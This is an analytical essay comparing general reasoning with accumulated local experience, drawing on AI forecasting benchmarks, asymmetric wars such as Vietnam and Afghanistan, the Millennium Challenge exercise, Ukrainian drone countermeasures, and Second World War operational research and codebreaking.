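In War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue that it is dangerous to assume human commanders' intuition gives them an advantage machines cannot match. Some people use this assumption to argue that humans should keep control of lethal decisions. War seldom offers the conditions in which expert intuition develops, because it is unpredictable and rare, and its feedback is delayed or confusing. People who make bad decisions in war can also be killed before they learn from them. Realistic training helps, but it cannot fully reproduce war. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the US Navy's most advanced ships, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake.

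This seems to contradict the view that warfare is a high-validity environment, but both could be largely true. Good moves in war may reliably improve a commander's chances even though few commanders fight often enough to learn which moves are good.

Hill and Gerras recommend that researchers assume humans have no inherent advantage over machines in military judgement, and then test that assumption. They do not claim that machines are already better. Their recommendation is reasonable, but their reasons for expecting machines to do well are weaker than their case against human intuition. They point out that simple formulas outperform experts in complex and noisy settings, but those formulas need many similar cases, which war doesn't provide. They also argue that an AI could survive its mistakes and learn from them. It could, but it would still have few wars to learn from. Its main advantage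 would have to come from learning more from each war, or from simulations accurate enough to replace some of them.

### Generalists and specialists as forecasters

Researchers can use forecasting to compare general skill with specialised knowledge, because everyone answers the same questions and the answers become known. In a 2005 study, Philip Tetlock found that highly educated and experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, arguing that nobody can predict large historical developments far ahead. If they are right, the result is weak evidence about the value of expertise where prediction is possible.

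Tetlock's later tournaments used questions with nearer deadlines, and the superforecasters did consistently well on many subjects in which they had no special background. Goldstein and colleagues compared forecasts from Tetlock's project with prices on a prediction market open only to American intelligence staff, who had access to secret information. The project's best method of combining forecasts was clearly more accurate, and this result is the source of the common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin later objected that much of the difference came from the method of combining forecasts. When the project's forecasters traded on a prediction market, they did only about as well as the analysts, though that is still impressive without secret information.

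Superforecasters also have a lot of practice at forecasting itself, even when the subject of a question is new to them. Their forecasts are scored, so they can see their mistakes. Some of this skill probably transfers between subjects. Larrick and Feiler cite experiments in which short lessons on statistics or on weighing costs and benefits improved people's reasoning about everyday decisions unrelated to the lessons. But they suspect that a generalist of this kind would be better at structuring a problem and gathering evidence than at judging which evidence matters most, which takes knowledge of the field.

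Recent forecasts about AI fit that view. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

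Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low partly because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Superforecasters may have been cautious for the same reason. This caution works well in most fields, but forecasters need some knowledge of a field to see when it won't.

Experts have also underestimated AI progress, though. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The questions are also not independent tests, because nearly all of them depend on how fast AI improves. Anyone who expected rapid progress, for good reasons or bad, would have done well on most of them. Some forecasts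 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, when the actual figure was 40.7%. Its respondents were also fairly close on most other tests, but they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. The evidence favoring specialists over superforecasters is therefore suggestive, but it rests largely on a single surprise, the speed of AI progress.

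### AI forecasters

AI models have become strong generalist forecasters. By October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in about a year on the leaderboard of ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting skill. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. One of them, built by Cassi AI, searches for recent information, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models.

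This comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that they normally work in teams and update their forecasts, which the test did not allow. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair.

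A more awkward problem is that forecasters could see the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or machine, reliably beat that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An AI system that matches superforecasters on these questions may therefore have shown mainly that it can use other people's judgement well. That skill is valuable to a newcomer, but only where others have already done the work and published the result.

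Others who followed the field closely that summer thought AI and the best human forecasters were nearly even. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the best humans were still slightly ahead and that AI would catch up in about six months. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) abandoned his view from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, though by then he was working with an AI forecasting company. On 20 August, a bot was leading the summer tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus.

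Metaculus also runs direct contests between professional forecasters and bots, which avoid the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to luck. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. A larger team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

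So in about a year, bots went from losing heavily to drawing level with professional forecasters. However, the two sides predicted the same events separately, and neither could gain by misleading the other. If they could study each other's forecasts and bet against them, each side would benefit from finding the other's habitual mistakes.

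## Wars that the stronger side lost

Armies, unlike forecasters, gain by misleading each other, and often one side knows the ground far better. The United States lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan to opponents who had much less money and equipment but had been fighting there for years. Political scientists who study such wars mostly measure strength in people, weapons and money, so their results alone don't show that a newcomer who reasons better would also lose to experienced defenders.

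### How often the weaker side wins

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was far more powerful. He measured power by multiplying a country's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because large states have other commitments, and included the war if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, the ratio was

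(194 million × 2.5 million ÷ 2) / (19 million × 256,000) ≈ 50.

The threshold is easier to meet than it sounds, because the measure multiplies population by number of soldiers. A country with 3.2 times as many of each as its opponent qualifies.

The stronger side won about 70% of these wars. But the weaker side's share of victories rose from about one in eight in the first half of the nineteenth century to more than half after 1950. (Stalemates and unfinished wars count as defeats for the stronger side.)

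The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that strong countries lose such wars because they have little at stake, while their weaker opponents are fighting for survival. When the war drags on, the strong country's voters or rival politicians force it to give up, even if its army is undefeated. On this account, the weaker side wins because it cares more about the outcome, not because of skill or reasoning.

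Arreguín-Toft thinks Mack's argument is only part of the answer. Strong states sometimes fight distant wars as if their survival depended on them. Britain did this in South Africa because it thought the sea route to India was in danger. Mack's argument also doesn't explain why some of these wars end quickly, or why weak countries have become more successful.

He attributes the result to how the two sides' strategies fit together. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla warfare by the weaker side or attacks on civilians by the stronger. If both sides use the same kind of strategy, the stronger side's power should decide the war. If they use opposite kinds, the weaker side can avoid that power and prolong the war. The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which the strategies matched, while the weaker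 side won 63% of those in which they differed. Wars between opposite strategies also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7.

The pattern is real, but it rests on few wars. His percentages imply that only about 22 of 170 wars pitted opposite approaches against each other, and that the weaker side won about 14 of them. Its other 36 or so victories came in wars where the approaches matched and it was expected to lose. Strategy also can't explain much of the rise in the weaker side's win rate, which was about 40 percentage points between the first half-century and the last. Opposite approaches became 16 points more common over that period and raise the weaker side's chance of winning by about 39 points, so they account for roughly 6 points of the rise.

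Some of the classification may also be circular. Arreguín-Toft treated a bombing campaign as an attack on civilians if it kept killing them after damage reports had cast serious doubt on whether it was working. A failing campaign was therefore more likely to fall into the category he predicted would fail.

Even so, two of his observations bear on experience. First, weak countries could borrow it. Mao Zedong's long guerrilla war in China became a model for rebels in Algeria, Cuba, Malaya and Vietnam, who did not have to work out the method for themselves. Second, a stronger side with enough time can remove the conditions that make local knowledge useful. When Russia fought the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus, Chechen marksmen would attack its columns and disappear into the beech forests. The Russians eventually cut down the forests and brought up heavy artillery, and resistance collapsed in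 1859, after a war that had begun in 1830.

### Soldiers who stayed in their vehicles

Guerrillas are hard to fight mainly because they look like civilians. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, argue that modern armies made this problem worse by mechanising. Until the First World War, soldiers got most of their food and fodder from the people around them, often by force, and so learned who lived where, who hated whom and who might help. A mechanised army brings its supplies from home and travels in vehicles, so it learns much less about the local people.

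One study covered 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and rebels who used guerrilla tactics. A government won if it destroyed the rebel organisation or conceded nothing. Great powers won 81% of these wars before the First World War and 40% afterwards, while the win rate for other states fell from 80% to 33%.

Lyall and Wilson divided armies after 1917 into four groups by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle. Going from the least to the most mechanised group halved the estimated chance of victory, with other factors held constant, though the plausible range ran from 7% to 89%. Since 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, compared with 41 of 103 for the rest. Governments also did worse as foreign occupiers and where people in the war zone spoke many languages. Both results fit the idea that local knowledge matters,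 but governments may also send helicopters to wars already going badly.

Lyall and Wilson compare two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004, and judge the 101st Air Assault Division relatively successful and the 4th Infantry Division a relative failure. The 4th had about ten soldiers for every armoured vehicle, while the 101st had about 68 soldiers per vehicle, and most of its vehicles were unarmoured. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The task force that included the 4th averaged 169 a day, mostly in vehicles, although it had 75% more soldiers. Officers who had patrolled on foot described learning the names of shopkeepers and imams, the short cuts, and which neighbourhoods had electricity. One said people talked to him more readily once he could discuss the area's history intelligently.

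The study calls this evidence suggestive, which is fair because it surveyed only 25 soldiers and marines, Wilson had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans, and the 4th's area included Saddam Hussein's home town. Still, the 101st was as foreign to Iraq as the 4th, and it became less ignorant within months because its soldiers met more people.

In *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, Van Wie, an American infantry officer, and Jacob Walden object that how an army uses its vehicles matters more than how many it has. Their main example is an armoured brigade that arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when insurgents held most of the city and made close to 100 attacks a day. The brigade used tanks to clear the insurgents out, then set up 12 outposts and sent more soldiers out on foot. Violence fell steadily over nine months, though this was not all due to the brigade, because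 local Sunni leaders were also turning against al-Qaeda at the time. But if Van Wie and Walden are right, a heavily equipped army can still acquire local knowledge once its commanders see that they need it.

A more damaging objection, from MacDonald's *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (2013), is that government victories declined because of politics. Nineteenth-century colonial powers had public support, few foreign rivals to restrain them and plenty of local collaborators, and they could choose which rebellions to fight. Their successors had none of these advantages. This undermines the comparison between centuries more than the comparison between two divisions in the same country and year.

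### Weapons, wealth and skill

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle asked the same question about conventional battles. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he sorted earlier theories by whether they credited victory to numbers, technology or force employment (how an army uses what it has). Biddle argued for force employment. He thought that since about 1918, armies had survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups while others fired, and defending in depth with reserves behind. Armies that mastered these methods could withstand weapons much better than their own, while other armies suffered very heavy losses.

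He tested this with statistics, computer simulations and three battles. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* notes that these battles seem to favour the rival theories. In March 1918 the Germans broke through on the Somme with few tanks and no great advantage in numbers. In July 1944 the British failed to break through in Normandy during Operation Goodwood, although they attacked on a narrow front with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans. The third was the Gulf War of 1991.

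In the Gulf War, the side with more recent combat experience lost. Iraq's army had fought Iran for eight years, while few of the American tank crews had ever been in combat. Yet the Americans defeated the Iraqis in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. They had much better weapons, but Biddle's simulations suggested that they would have lost far more tanks if the Iraqis had dug in properly and posted guards to give warning. The American crews had also trained in mock battles against a skilled opposing force in the California desert. They evidently learned more of what they needed for this war from realistic practice than the Iraqis did from eight years of fighting Iran.

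According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), Michael Beckley found that income per person was the best single predictor of who won 381 battles since 1900. That could be compatible with Biddle's theory, since richer countries can afford better education and training. But *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and relative military capability as predictors of victory in wars between states, and found military capability the most powerful and consistent of the three. The findings may differ because battles and wars are won for different reasons, since a country can lose several battles and still have more soldiers to send.

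Few such studies measure experience directly, but the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton did in 1980, using about 300 land battles. Victory tended to go to generals with more years of experience and a longer run of earlier wins, and to those who attacked. This is weaker evidence for experience than it appears. A general with a good army wins battles, keeps his command and gains experience, while losing generals are more likely to be dismissed, captured or killed. A general's record therefore partly measures his army. Simonton's data also cannot show whether a brilliant beginner would have done better, because armies rarely put beginners in command.

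### Vietnam

The American war in Vietnam comes closest to a contest between general reasoning and local experience. Robert McNamara, secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968, had taught at Harvard Business School, used statistics to plan bombing in the Second World War and run the Ford Motor Company. He hired many talented young analysts for his department. He later admitted that he and his colleagues had known almost nothing about Vietnam.

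The Americans measured what they could, including enemy dead, weapons captured and bombs dropped. From 1967, their advisers also graded the security of each village every month. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, was trying to reach a "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose men faster than it could replace them, so counting the dead was a sensible way to measure progress. But officers knew that their careers depended on the counts. Douglas Kinnard later surveyed American generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61% said that units often inflated the counts.

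The plan would have failed even with accurate counts. The Americans could kill large numbers of enemy soldiers only in combat, and the enemy usually decided when to fight, so it could fight less whenever its losses became too high. It could also replace losses from the roughly 200,000 young men who reached military age in North Vietnam each year. McNamara's Office of Systems Analysis studied reports of firefights, found that the enemy had started most of them, and concluded in 1967 that sending more American troops would not wear the enemy down. The analysts thus corrected part of the error by reasoning from data, but this took two years of war and did not change Westmoreland's strategy.

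The United States began bombing North Vietnam in March 1965. The CIA estimated that in 1966 the bombing cost nearly $10 for every dollar of damage it did. It was meant to make the North's leaders stop supporting the war in the South, but nobody could measure how close they were to doing so. According to Arreguín-Toft, McNamara concluded in 1967 that there might be a breaking point, but that reaching it would amount to virtual genocide.

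The Americans had warnings. In September 1964 the Pentagon held a war game, Sigma II, in which the players representing North Vietnam responded to American bombing by sending more men south. By imagining themselves in Hanoi, these players made a better forecast than the planners. This suggests that the planners failed partly through inattention, and that better reasoners might have avoided the failure without any experience of Vietnam.

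North Vietnam's leaders had been learning from experience since 1946, when they went to war with France. In 1951 their commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, sent massed infantry against French positions in the Red River delta, lost thousands of men to artillery and napalm, and returned to fighting in the hills. Three years later, at the remote French base of Dien Bien Phu, he called off a planned quick assault and spent weeks having heavy guns hauled into protected positions on the surrounding hills. He took the base after an eight-week siege. Most of the French army in Indochina was still intact, but the government in Paris no longer wanted to fight. The Vietnamese had now seen a Western power give up a war it could have continued.

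The North Vietnamese kept learning after the Americans arrived. They studied the first big battles of 1965 and 1966 and concluded that their regular units would almost always lose in the open. They began to fight so close to American troops that the Americans could not call in artillery or aircraft without hitting their own men, and they shifted more effort to guerrilla war. Arreguín-Toft points out that North Vietnam could switch more easily because it had separate forces trained for conventional and guerrilla warfare. The Americans adapted too. Some marines lived in villages and patrolled with local militia, which worked but was slow.

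Hanoi still made mistakes despite its experience. In the Tet Offensive of early 1968, its forces attacked cities across the South, hoping to start a general uprising. No uprising followed, and they suffered terrible losses, much as they had in 1951. But Westmoreland had recently assured Americans that the enemy was close to defeat, and the scale of the attack made this hard to believe. The offensive failed militarily but helped Hanoi win the war politically, in a way its planners had not expected.

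North Vietnam launched another huge offensive in 1972, so Arreguín-Toft goes too far when he writes that American forces had defeated it militarily by 1969. But the Americans did leave because of opinion at home, as Mack's theory predicts. The Vietnamese government later put its side's military dead at 1.1 million, about 3% of the country's population. The United States lost about 58,000, or 0.03% of its population. A country that is willing to bear a hundred times the losses, relative to its population, has an enormous advantage however well either side reasons.

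Even so, unequal resolve does not excuse the American planners. A good model of an opponent includes how much that opponent will endure, and the planners' strategy depended on this. They knew the facts about France's defeat but misjudged what those facts implied.

### Afghanistan

In October 2001 the United States attacked Afghanistan, whose Taliban government was sheltering al-Qaeda. A few hundred American special forces and CIA officers joined Afghan opponents of the Taliban and directed air strikes for them. Kabul fell in five weeks and Kandahar, the last Taliban stronghold, in two months. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the book that grew out of his article, Arreguín-Toft (2005) used his theory to explain how the Americans had won in a few months.

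The newcomers had experienced allies, so this was not a victory of technology over local knowledge. Air strikes also began to lose their advantage at once. Biddle found that Taliban troops in exposed positions were easy targets in October, but within weeks the survivors were hiding and dispersing so well that ground troops had to find them.

The Taliban's leaders escaped, many of them to Pakistan, and began a guerrilla war. It lasted until August 2021, when the Americans were almost gone and the Taliban took Kabul nine days after capturing their first provincial capital. Judged in 2002, the war was a quick win for the stronger side, but by 2021 it was a defeat. Bombing had been enough to drive the Taliban from power, but the final outcome depended on creating a government that Afghans would fight for, which bombing could not do.

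Americans had twenty years to learn how to do that, but few individuals had more than one or two. Army units usually served for about a year, marines for seven months and most diplomats for a year. In its 2021 report *What We Need to Learn*, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, an American government watchdog, called the result "annual lobotomies". New arrivals started from scratch and repeated their predecessors' mistakes. The armed forces had not kept the lesson of Vietnam, where people had made the same complaint about one-year tours.

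Handing over files would have solved only part of the problem, because some of the knowledge depended on personal relationships. In Iraq, officers told Lyall and Wilson that information dried up towards the end of their tours. Iraqis cut their ties to protect themselves because they expected the unit to leave and did not yet trust its replacement.

There was good reason to keep tours short, since people break down if they stay at war too long, and nobody has tested how the war would have gone with longer ones. Other factors probably mattered more. The Taliban had a refuge in Pakistan, the Afghan government was corrupt and depended on American aircraft and mechanics, and the United States had signed an agreement in 2020 to leave. Still, the short tours left American forces with far less than twenty years of experience after twenty years of war. A newcomer that kept its memory throughout, as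 an AI system might, would have lost less of that experience.

### An exercise that ended too early

The case people most often cite for low-tech cunning against high-tech planning is an exercise. In the summer of 2002, the American military held Millennium Challenge, a three-week war game that cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with thousands of real troops. A Blue team, representing the United States, tested new methods that relied on better information and faster decisions. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red team, which represented a hostile country on the Persian Gulf.

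Blue expected to listen to Red's communications. Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier and launched aircraft with signal lights instead of radio. When Blue sent an ultimatum, he concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. He fired a large salvo of missiles at the fleet from land, aircraft and boats, and sent in swarms of small craft, some on suicide missions. In the simulation, Red sank at least 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

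The organisers then restored the ships and continued. They restricted Red's play, ordering it to switch on radars that Blue could destroy and forbidding it to shoot down aircraft carrying troops. Van Riper stepped down as commander when he found that others were overruling his orders, and Blue won. He said publicly that the exercise had been rigged to approve ideas the military already liked. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, replied that it was an experiment, and that thousands of troops were waiting to practise later stages that could not take place without the fleet. The command acknowledged in its final report that the constraints on Red had ended up scripting the outcome.

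The organisers had a good reason to restore the ships, but they had no good reason to present the rest of the exercise as evidence that Blue's methods worked against an opponent free to choose its own tactics. Van Riper's success also doesn't show that a real fleet would have sunk, because the result depended on how the software modelled missiles and defences and on where the exercise had placed the ships.

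Van Riper had spent about forty years in the Marine Corps and had commanded its war college, so the case also doesn't show a clever outsider beating experienced professionals. He was free to think for himself, while Blue was tied to the methods it was supposed to test. The most useful experiment would have been a second round under the same rules, with Blue now aware of the couriers and the small boats. The result could have shown whether Van Riper had found a lasting weakness or a surprise that would work only once.

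### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has provided many such second rounds. Both sides use small drones that pilots steer using video from an onboard camera, and each tries to jam the radio link between the other's pilots and drones. Goldman and Grossman (2026) describe in *From Data to Victory* how each side got around the jamming.

In 2024 Ukraine began to use drones that could finish an attack without a pilot. The operator flies the drone towards the target and marks the target in the video before the drone comes within range of the jammers. An image-recognition program then takes over. In each new frame it scores patches of the picture by how likely they are to be the target, and steers towards the best match. Jamming no longer helps, because the drone doesn't need the radio link. More expensive weapons had used the technique since the 1970s, but Ukraine made it cheap and put it into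 use.

In 2025 Russia regained the advantage with a simpler idea, flying drones that unrolled a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable carried the video and commands and could not be jammed, so the pilot stayed in control all the way to the target. Goldman and Grossman expected the contest to change again before their article appeared.

So an important advantage lasted about a year. Drone pilots get feedback much more often than generals, since they fly many missions and usually see within minutes whether one has worked. People can therefore learn how to hit a tank much faster than they can learn which wars to fight. In the parts of war where learning is fast, a newcomer with a better idea might win at first but would have to keep finding better ideas to stay ahead.

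### From strength to reasoning

These wars are better evidence about equipment than about thinking. Engineers did a great deal of reasoning to design a helicopter, but they did it years earlier, about a different problem. Much of the American army in Vietnam had been built to fight the Soviet Union in Europe, and having such an army does not make a commander better at working out which villagers support the enemy. Its defeats therefore show that superior weapons did not make up for ignorance of the country, but they leave open how far superior reasoning could.

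The famous defeats are also a biased sample. People remember Vietnam because the result was surprising, and few outside the subject have heard of the many colonial wars that the stronger side won. Even full lists of wars leave out cases where a weak country gave in to a threat, or where a rebellion collapsed before enough people had died to count as a war. These omissions make the weaker side look more successful than it is.

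The remaining argument is about information. In Vietnam and Iraq, the Americans most needed to know who supported the enemy, whom people trusted and how much the enemy would endure, and they learned little of this from aircraft and statistics. They could learn some of it quite quickly in other ways. The soldiers of the 101st were not unusually brilliant, but after a year of foot patrols they knew far more about northern Iraq than when they arrived. A better reasoner would presumably have learned more from each conversation, but would still have depended on Iraqis who had reasons to stay silent or lie.

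## Outsiders who beat experienced opponents quickly

Civilians who reasoned from data did better against German U-boats than McNamara's analysts did in Vietnam. In the Second World War, British scientists, most of them new to naval war, changed how aircraft attacked U-boats and how merchant ships crossed the Atlantic, while British codebreakers read many of the U-boats' messages. Four centuries earlier, a few hundred Spaniards helped bring down the Aztec and Inca empires within a few years of landing. In all three cases, newcomers beat opponents who had been there much longer, but they also had advantages besides good reasoning.

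### Depth charges

In 1941 the physicist Patrick Blackett joined Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted U-boats, and set up a section of scientists to study its operations. The work became known as operational research, the scientific study of how armed forces use their resources.

Aircraft attacked U-boats with depth charges, which explode under water. Crews at first set them to explode at 100 to 150 feet, according to *Blackett's War*, the naval analyst McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's book of the same name. On average, an aircraft arrived 50 seconds after the U-boat had dived, by which time the U-boat could have reached roughly that depth. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) reports that up to August 1941, only about 1% of attacks definitely sank a U-boat and another 2.5% probably did.

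E. J. Williams, a physicist working with Blackett, realised that crews should aim at U-boats on or near the surface rather than at the average U-boat. By the time a U-boat was 100 feet down, it had also moved sideways, and nobody knew in which direction. In about 40% of attacks, however, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds, so the crews knew where it was but set their charges too deep to hurt it. A charge was lethal only within 15 to 20 feet, and the keel of a surfaced U-boat was about 15 feet down, so a charge that exploded at 100 feet was at least 65 feet too deep. Williams recommended shallower settings and a tighter pattern of charges.

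Lancaster University gives the new settings as 50 feet by the end of 1941 and 25 feet from the summer of 1942. In the second half of 1942, 7% of attacks sank the U-boat. By 1944, about 40% of attacks on visible U-boats sank them.

Williams's reasoning was excellent, but it does not account for the whole rise. A paper from December 1939 had already made his main point, and Coastal Command's staff knew that surfaced U-boats were the best targets. Part of the difficulty was mechanical, since no trigger worked at 25 feet until July 1942. Colin Baxter emphasises a stronger explosive, Torpex, which arrived in the same year. The chance of catching a U-boat within the lethal distance grows with the cube of that distance, so a 20% increase in the distance raises the chance by 73% (1.2³ − 1). The changes came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

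The data came from crews who had been attacking U-boats for two years, and experienced naval officers worked with the scientists. Blackett was not a complete outsider either. He had trained as a naval officer and, according to the Nobel Prize's *Patrick M.S. Blackett*, fought at the Falklands and Jutland in the First World War. Williams and the biologist C. H. Waddington, who later ran the section, better fit the description of a clever newcomer.

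They brought mainly a grasp of probability. Blackett gave an example in a 1941 note. Engineers calculate that weapon A is 50% more effective than weapon B, but in action A succeeds twice and B four times. If crews used both weapons equally often and the engineers were right, B would still get at least four of the six successes 18% of the time, so the results are a poor reason to switch from A to B.

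The scientists were less reliable on matters that depended on a crew's skill. They promoted a low-level bombsight that turned out badly and were pessimistic about the one that eventually worked. Crews who judged the moment of release by eye were extremely accurate and sank more U-boats than those who used a bombsight.

### Why large convoys were safer

Blackett moved to the Admiralty, which ran the navy, around the start of 1942. Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys guarded by warships, and naval doctrine held that large convoys were dangerous. Blackett found that large convoys lost about the same number of ships as small ones, so a ship was much safer in a large convoy.

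American naval analysts later published similar figures in *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* (1946). They covered convoys crossing the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943:

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Average ships sunk per convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

Geometry explains much of this. If each ship takes up an area of sea a, a convoy of N ships covers an area Na. If the convoy is roughly circular, the perimeter that the escorts have to guard is

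P = 2√(πaN).

Doubling the number of ships therefore lengthens the perimeter by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41. With 120 merchant ships and 24 escorts, the Admiralty could send four convoys of 30 ships with six escorts each, or two convoys of 60 with twelve each. Each larger convoy needs about 8.5 escorts (6 × 1.41) to be as well guarded as a smaller one, so it has three or four to spare. If every convoy loses one ship, using the larger convoys cuts the total loss from four ships to two, or from 3.3% to 1.7%.

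A U-boat that got past the escorts also gained little from the extra targets, because its torpedoes could cross only three or four columns of ships before running out of fuel. And two large convoys were harder to find than four small ones. The American analysts estimated that the distance at which a U-boat detected a convoy grew with the cube root of the number of ships. Doubling the size of convoys would therefore halve their number but make each detectable from 26% further away, so U-boats would find 63% as many convoys (0.5 × 1.26 = 0.63).

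According to McCue, Blackett found the pattern in the records, and another analyst later explained it with this geometry. Before recommending larger convoys, Blackett asked himself which size he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic in. Philip Morse's American team also succeeded, but worked in the opposite order. They looked at a few reports, talked to some officers, and spent a week working out a theory of submarine search before turning to the data, which they still needed.

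Larger convoys were only one reason why the U-boats failed in 1943. In late 1942, U-boats in contact with a convoy torpedoed an average of 1.75 ships a day when the convoy had no air cover and 0.60 when it did. Large convoys also kept ships waiting longer in port. If a round trip took 30 days instead of 25, a ship would deliver a sixth less cargo.

### What the navy had forgotten

Waters (2023) points out in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* that naval commanders in the age of sail already knew large convoys were safer. Waters, a naval officer, wrote the Admiralty's internal history of the battle after the war. In the basement of the building where Blackett had worked, he found convoy records from 1918. Atlantic convoys had averaged 15 ships and Mediterranean ones 7.5, and the share of ships lost in the Mediterranean was exactly twice as high. Waters thinks Blackett's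 team could have used these records to establish within hours that larger convoys were safer, a year earlier than it did.

That may be too confident, because Waters puzzled over the same loss rates for several years. He solved the problem only after mentioning it to a physicist in the building, who told him at once that the loss rate falls in proportion to the size of the convoy. Waters had the experience and the records, but he needed someone else's general reasoning to see the pattern in them. The physicist, however, had not gone looking for the records and might never have asked the question.

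Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, had been a U-boat captain in the First World War. He could send more U-boats against each convoy, but a convoy's perimeter would still grow more slowly than its number of ships. Lloyd argues in a thesis that Dönitz wasted many of his U-boats by telling captains to attack individually instead of firing together, and that he lacked effective operational research. The first claim rests on a computer model of hypothetical battles. Germany had plenty of able scientists, so the two sides probably differed less in ability than in whether commanders showed scientists the records and listened to them.

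### Bletchley Park

Alastair Denniston, the head of Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park, had been a codebreaker in the First World War. According to Jack Copeland, he spent 1937 and 1938 recruiting "men of the Professor type", mainly from Oxford and Cambridge. Chess players and crossword solvers followed. Smith (1998) describes a recruitment test that required candidates to finish the *Daily Telegraph* crossword in under 12 minutes. This test selected for general reasoning, but the newspaper's competition took place in January 1942, well after the first successes.

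The main target was Enigma, a machine that scrambled each letter through turning rotors and a plugboard. On the army's version, an operator chose three of five rotors in order (60 ways), set their starting positions (26³ = 17,576 ways) and joined ten pairs of letters on the plugboard (about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ ways). That makes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings, far too many to try one by one.

Polish mathematicians were the first to break the German military's Enigma cipher. According to the British Library, Poland had been reading German military ciphers until they began to change in 1926, and in 1932 it set up a team of young mathematicians from the University of Poznań. One of them, Marian Rejewski, worked out the wiring of Enigma's rotors within a few months. He used the mathematics of permutations, helped by lists of settings that French intelligence had bought from a German official. He also needed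 to know the order in which the keys were connected to the rotors, which Dilly Knox, one of Britain's most experienced codebreakers, had failed to find. Rejewski correctly guessed that it was alphabetical.

In late 1938 Germany increased the number of rotors from three to five. This raised the number of possible rotor orders from 6 to 60, and the Poles didn't have enough equipment to keep up. In July 1939, weeks before the war, they showed their methods to the British and French and gave each a copy of the machine. Britain had the money to continue, and by early 1945 Bletchley Park employed about 9,000 people.

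Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman, both Cambridge mathematicians, designed a machine called the bombe that tested guesses about what a message said:

1. A codebreaker guessed a phrase that the message probably contained, such as the opening of a weather report.
2. He slid the phrase along the coded text. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so he could rule out any position where two letters matched. For a phrase of 20 letters, this removed about 1 − (25/26)²⁰ = 54% of the positions.
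3. The bombe ran through the rotor positions and rejected any that would require a contradiction, such as one letter being plugged to two others. In this way it avoided having to try all the plugboard settings.

The reasoning was brilliant, but it depended on German operators sending predictable phrases. Some also used a girlfriend's name or neighbouring letters on the keyboard as starting positions. The navy was more careful, and Bletchley Park did not read its messages regularly until 1941, after British sailors captured codebooks and lists of settings from German ships and a U-boat.

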